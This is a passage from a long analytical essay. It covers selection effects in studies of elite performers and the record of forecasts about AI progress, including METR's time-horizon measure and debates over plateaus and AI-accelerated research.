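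Range restriction weakens the correlation but can't reverse it in this model. Someone's expected early level is half their adult level, measured in standard deviations from the average. Adults 3 standard deviations above average had an average early level of 1.5, and those 4 above averaged 2.0. Choosing people by adult performance doesn't change either average, so the very best should still have been ahead of the nearly best when young.

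In the third row, early performance helps people get into the sample. People with a weak start need an exceptional adult career to qualify, while people with a brilliant start can qualify with a less impressive one. This produces a strong negative correlation between early and adult performance within the sample.

The review's main comparisons look more like the second row. It classifies athletes by senior results, chess players by senior ranking, and scientists by whether they won or were nominated for a prize. As another comment on The Common Reader notes, the problem comes from mixing early and adult elites in one sample, and looking back from a group of elite adults avoids it. The simplest version of the objection therefore doesn't explain the reversal.

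### What could still reverse the relationship

Early performance can affect who is in the sample even if researchers look only at adult results. Young athletes who do well get coaching, money and places in academies, while those who do less well may give up unless they are improving unusually fast. The next table describes an invented group of athletes who would all reach at least national class if they continued.

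| | Heading for national class | Heading for world class |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at 14 | 400 | 100 |
| Weaker at 14 | 900 | 150 |
| Share who were strong at 14 | 31% | 40% |
| Weaker at 14, after some quit | 180 | 150 |
| Share who were strong at 14, after some quit | 69% | 40% |

If nobody quits, the world-class athletes are more likely than the national-class athletes to have been strong at 14. Suppose instead that 80% of the weaker 14-year-olds heading for national class quit, because nobody supports them and they can't see themselves winning medals, while everyone heading for world class continues. The world-class athletes are then *less* likely than the remaining national-class athletes to have been strong at 14, even though strong 14-year-olds were more likely to reach world class.

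Something similar could happen in science. If colleagues nominate people for a Nobel Prize partly because of a long and well-known record, a scientist with an undistinguished early career would need a more important discovery to be nominated. Nominees with slow starts would then be more likely to win. This is plausible, but comparing laureates with other nominees can't show whether it happened.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, develops the argument with simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of something that helps early in development. The results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. The paper also notes that people can reach outstanding performance in more than one way, whereas the calculations above assumed a single joint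 normal distribution.

A reversal can occur even if nobody quits, provided that adult performance varies more among slow starters than among fast starters. Suppose 100,000 of a million young people are fast starters. As adults, the fast starters average 2 on a performance scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the slow starters average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Adult performance | Fast starters | Slow starters | Share who started fast |
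|---|---|---|---|
| Between 3 and 4 | 2,272 | 1,186 | 66% |
| Above 4 | 3 | 29 | 10% |

Fast starters make up most of the second-highest level but are rare at the highest. This pattern is accurate and includes every adult in the example. But a fast start doesn't reduce anyone's chance of getting above 4, which is about 3 in 100,000 for both fast and slow starters, and it makes reaching at least 3 about 17 times as likely. A parent who saw only the two elite groups might wrongly conclude that a child should slow down.

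Güllich and colleagues anticipated a statistical objection, arguing that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean could explain why early and peak performance are negatively related among the best, or why the same predictors have opposite signs for juniors and seniors. The calculation for the top 1% by adult performance supports them on range restriction. But they don't address selection that depends on early performance, which can produce both patterns, and they don't appear to have published a reply to that criticism.

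The best way to settle the dispute would be to follow everyone who takes up a sport, including those who quit, and compare how many fast and slow starters reach world class. The odds ratio of 49, which strongly favours early stars, comes from roughly this kind of data. But it covers only the odds of reaching international senior championships, so it doesn't show who is most likely to win there.

### Early growth spurts

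Results in youth sport also depend on physical maturity, which matters much less in chess and science. Boys have their growth spurt at around 14 on average, but the timing can easily differ by two years or more among healthy boys. At 14, one boy may have almost reached his adult height while another has barely started his spurt. The boy who matures earlier is usually taller, heavier, stronger and faster, and wins more races. By 20 the other has caught up in growth, and the advantage has gone. Girls go through the same process about two years earlier.

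A high score at 14 therefore reflects maturity as well as talent. Suppose the two are unrelated and contribute equally to differences in junior performance, but only talent matters in adulthood. The correlation between junior and adult performance would then be 0.71. The top 1% of juniors would average 2.7 standard deviations above their peers at 14 but only 1.9 as adults, even if they all kept training just as hard.

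Birth dates add to the problem. Youth teams usually group children by year of birth, so a child born in January can be almost a year older than a teammate born in December. Correcting for birth date doesn't correct for maturity, because a child can be old for the group but late to mature, or young for the group but early to mature.

Differences in maturity help explain why so many junior stars do not reach the senior elite. On their own, these differences would only weaken the link between junior and senior results, as range restriction does. They could make world-class athletes look *worse* at 14 than national-class ones only if early developers were more common in the national-class group. That could happen if academies pick early developers and support them until they reach a respectable senior level, while late developers of similar talent give up. Some researchers also suspect that late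 developers who stay benefit from having had to rely on skill and tactics against bigger opponents.

Researchers could check this by estimating how mature each child was at the time of the early results, for example from the share of predicted adult height the child had reached. If world-class athletes were still behind after that adjustment, early maturity would not be the reason. The effect of maturity also varies between sports. In women's gymnastics, where being small and light helps, late developers often have the temporary advantage.

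### Whom should a programme pick?

Güllich and colleagues write that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that want to produce the world's best adults. They suggest looking for young people who are above average but not at the top, and who practise several disciplines. They also recommend that a youth football coach, for example, encourage players to spend two sessions a week on another sport.

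The advice on training goes beyond the evidence, because all these studies only observed what people chose to do. Children who play three sports may have more energy, richer parents or more natural athletic ability than children who play one. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* sensibly tells parents wondering whether their child should specialise that one study rarely gives the best answer.

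The advice on selection conflicts with the review's own figures, at least for programmes that want to produce international athletes. In the example of 100,000 young athletes, a programme that fills 1,000 places with the elite juniors gets 180 future elite seniors. If it picks 1,000 of the others at random, it gets about 5. Even if all 463 late risers were in the better half of the others, picking at random from that half would yield only about 9. Information about practice in other sports might raise that number, but it would have to raise it about twentyfold to match the elite juniors.

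A programme that selects only elite juniors misses 463 of the 643 future elite seniors. It could also admit new athletes at 16, 18 and 20, when more of their development is visible and most have finished growing. This would give it a chance of finding some of the 463 while keeping the 180 it selected as juniors.

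## Forecasts of AI drawn from early progress

A learner's ceiling belongs to a particular method, material and test, but a field such as AI keeps none of these fixed. When a method stalls, researchers look for another, and over the years they also get more money, faster computers and different goals. The field's curve is therefore a chain of curves. In an invented example, three methods follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and researchers always use whichever is best at the time:

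| Year | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 27 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 11 | 10 | 95 | 119 | 119 |
| 15 | 10 | 100 | 881 | 881 |

A forecaster who fitted an S-curve in year 5 could predict the first method's ceiling exactly and still underestimate the field's level in year 15 by a factor of almost 90. A forecaster in year 15 who had noticed roughly tenfold gains every five years might expect nearly 10,000 by year 20. Reaching that would take a fourth method, and the first three curves don't show whether one exists.

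### Sixty Russian sentences

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation might be achieved in important fields within five years, perhaps three. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its designers had chosen the sentences to suit it.

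In 1966, ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. The committee printed samples of recent output in its report and remarked that the sentences machines had translated in 1954 were more readable. The newer output was harder to read because the programs now had to translate ordinary text, not because they had become worse.

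Dostert extrapolated from a score on selected sentences, wrongly assuming that ordinary text would only require more words and more rules. If a sentence has ten ambiguous words with two possible translations each, there are 1,024 combinations to choose from, but with five translations each, there are almost 10 million. Rules that can handle the first case may be of little use in the second.

ALPAC then forecast that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". American funding for the research collapsed. But the US Air Force began using a system called Systran for rough translations in 1970, and Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016. The committee was fairly accurate about the methods it had examined, which researchers eventually surpassed by adopting different ones.

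### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work on machine translation full-time, later became one of its main critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited him with identifying the *first-step fallacy*, which Dreyfus thought AI researchers had committed repeatedly. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A program does a small part of what the goal requires.
2. Later programs do a larger part.
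3. The work is therefore on a path to the goal, and enough further steps will reach it.

Early progress in AI supports a forecast of later success only if the remaining work resembles the work already done. Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared such forecasts to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Each taller tree brings the monkey measurably closer, but no tree is tall enough to reach the moon.

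Early chess programs, unlike translation programs built from hand-written rules, used a method that could eventually reach the goal forecasters had set. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997 for a program to beat Garry Kasparov, and that program still worked by searching through possible moves, as the early ones had, but with far more computing power.

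The goal may still be within reach even when a forecast rests on this fallacy. Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that no computer could translate "The box was in the pen" when the pen is a child's playpen, because this takes knowledge about the sizes of boxes and pens that nobody could supply in full. Current language models translate the sentence easily because they learned enough about boxes and pens from text, a method Bar-Hillel didn't consider. He was right to object to the optimists' reasoning, but his own forecast assumed that no new method would overcome the obstacle.

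### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

The forecast was that AI would read medical images and that no new radiologists would be needed. The second part clearly failed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Hinton has since admitted that his predictions about jobs were wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About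 What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a column on a conservative news site.

Hinton extrapolated from fast gains in image recognition and wrongly assumed that reading images is most of a radiologist's job. In one study that Mousa cites, it took up 36% of radiologists' time. If software did all of that work and nothing else changed, the same staff could handle about 56% more patients. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than that, and cheaper, faster scans tend to increase demand.

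Driverless cars also had a fast start. In a 2004 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. The following year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Neither happened on time, and Ford shut down its driverless car venture in 2022.

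But Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The forecasters correctly predicted the capability but misjudged when it would arrive and how widely it would spread.

Forecasters of driverless cars had extrapolated from performance in common situations, but a car also has to cope with very many rare ones. In Novikov's model, with situation frequencies that make the unmastered share inversely proportional to the square root of experience, going from 90% mastery to 99.9% takes 10,000 times as much experience. We would expect such a curve to produce impressive demonstrations long before a safe product. A company can shorten the wait by operating only in mapped areas, which removes some of the rare situations.

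### The scaling wall of late 2024

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

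The reports may well have been right about pretraining at the time. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement for its size. But two months before the reports, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. As in the invented chain of methods, forecasters can correctly detect that one method's gains are slowing and miss the next method, whose performance may still be low.

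It was wrong to assume that pretraining would remain the only important source of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls arguing in March 2025 that there were four sources: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and building software that lets it act as an agent. Todd expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

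### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Even Todd's forecasts were too low. Extending the trend, he had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

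Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that allowing six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

The miss on FrontierMath looks so large partly because scores change fastest in the middle of an S-curve. If skill rises by 3 points a year, as in the hypothetical tests in the section on plateaus, a system's score goes from 32% to 94% in 14 months, so a timing error of about a year can produce an error of 62 percentage points. But most of the forecasting errors were in the same direction, whereas random timing errors would have gone both ways.

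At least one economic effect of AI, like the gains in test scores, arrived earlier than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

AI Forecast Ledger gives a very different impression, because only one of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026 came true. All four misses were too optimistic, and three came from company leaders, including a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and grades each as a hit or miss at its deadline, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd measures how early or late each forecast was, which is more useful for judging a trend.

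Todd's "almost everyone" also has exceptions outside the companies. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described superintelligent AI arriving within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revising this to about 75%. At 75%, the progress predicted for 12 months would take 16. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but its unadjusted forecasts would still have been closer than those of most people Todd scored.

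### Measuring progress in hours of human work

Many of these forecasts rely on a measure from METR, a research organisation in California that tests what AI systems can do. Its researchers wanted a quantity that, unlike a test score, could keep growing. They chose the length of the tasks that a system can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The method, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has three steps:

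1. Professionals attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks while METR times them. The average of the successful times (a geometric mean) is the task's length. Where there are too few successes, METR uses an estimate.
2. The AI system attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the system's chance of success at each length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. This is the system's *time horizon*.

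The curve in the last step is

log odds of success = α − β · log₂(t)

where t is the task's length in minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of α = 3 and β = 0.5, the time horizon is 64 minutes. The system succeeds on 73% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of tasks that take a bit over four hours. For an 80% chance of success, the task can't be longer than about nine minutes.

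A time horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the system works alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in that time. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR adds that the professionals it timed had little context for the tasks, so they resemble a new contractor more than an experienced employee.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
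|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. The method does not force this measured trend to be exponential, because METR fits each system separately and uses release dates only to draw the chart.

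Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how hard the trend was to forecast, even for a specialist. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low. Only months earlier, a forecast had proved too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 managed a little over two.

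The measure has also become less precise as systems have improved. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.5's five hours would give about 7.4 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. That is well inside the interval, so this result alone can't show that progress had sped up. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but few of the tasks were too hard for the newest systems. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

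METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Some plausible errors in those times would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the time horizons are too, so the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

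Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally large improvements, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from which systems solved it. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect the same relation between length and difficulty in tasks longer than those tested so far. The trend has held for tasks of up to a day of human work, but it may speed up or slow down when tasks take a month.

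### An S-curve that the next model broke

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so if the curve is right, growth began to slow after that date.

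Their prediction implied a ceiling of twice the value at the midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The midpoint value was therefore around 1 hour 40 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above three and a half hours. METR had published it in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the model wasn't among the paper's 15. Claude Opus 4.6 followed within days of the paper, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is well above three and a half. METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

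The curve had fitted the earlier data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, while METR minimised it in the logarithm of minutes. Minimising the error in minutes gives little weight to models from before 2024, because their time horizons were only a few minutes long. The fit therefore depended on a handful of models from about one year. Early data from a logistic curve also fit a wide range of ceilings, which METR gives as a reason for not fitting one at all. This is a good reason to distrust any estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

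Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a system's capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version, in which capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. With three curves, capability at first grows about 20-fold per unit of time, then about 7-fold after the first midpoint and 3-fold after the second, before levelling off. The percentage growth rate of a product of a fixed set of S-curves can fall but never rise. So if the doubling time really has fallen from 196 days to 131, a new factor must have been added. Reasoning is an obvious candidate, and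 the full model allows for it.

The two-part model has done better than the single curve, but later results don't support it either. An exponential that doubles every seven months from GPT-5's level reaches a little under seven hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 probably passed that in February. METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. The plateau the model predicted from the middle of the year hasn't appeared on tasks that a program can check.

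Ge and colleagues said they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. They have a point, since the exponential forecast has held up because new methods kept arriving, and the data can't show that they will continue to.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Progress could become even faster because AI systems now do part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and interviews to estimate the acceleration. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing.

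Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For example, if the first doubling of the pace of research took 12 months and each further doubling requires the same amount of research, the second takes 6 months at the doubled pace, the third takes 3, and so on. All the remaining doublings then fit into the 12 months after the first.

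The predicted explosion depends on the assumption that each doubling requires the same amount of research. If each requires twice as much as the last, because researchers find the easier ideas first, every doubling takes 12 months, and progress is still very fast but doesn't explode. One observed doubling is consistent with either assumption. Outsiders also can't examine the data closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations.

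In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that these extrapolations start from the wrong numbers. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their staff use AI for real research. Naam compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in this research with the length predicted from benchmark scores for the same models. The predicted length is 33 times the actual length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The actual length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

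Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as specified, an objection that Naam discusses. If one real task in six is like that, a system has to succeed on 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, whose 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, this alone would make the measured time horizon nine times shorter. A gap of about four times would remain, and METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is a strong argument against reading METR's chart as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary workplace, but it is weaker evidence about the trend because it covers only a few months.

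METR has started to test the kind of work that its original tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on the new evaluations, and Newsroom America describes two that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may explain why coding and mathematics have improved faster.

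Forecasting automated research from a time horizon in coding assumes that the remaining work resembles the part that AI already does, which is the premise missing from the first-step fallacy. The failed evaluation designs suggest that some of it doesn't yet. But a result of zero is weak evidence of how far away success is, as the leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities.

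Radiology fits their argument well, since hospitals kept hiring radiologists while the software improved. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fits it less well, because customers adopted the products faster than superforecasters expected. But revenue only shows that customers are paying, and an organisation can buy AI for every employee in a month and still take years to reorganise the work around it.

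In Cotra's scenario, capabilities could also accelerate while most workplaces stayed much the same, because an AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators to change. Kapoor and colleagues' argument would then remain right about the wider economy for a while, but we could learn little from it about the laboratories. How long that could last depends largely on whether AI gets better at the open-ended parts of research, such as choosing which question to work on.
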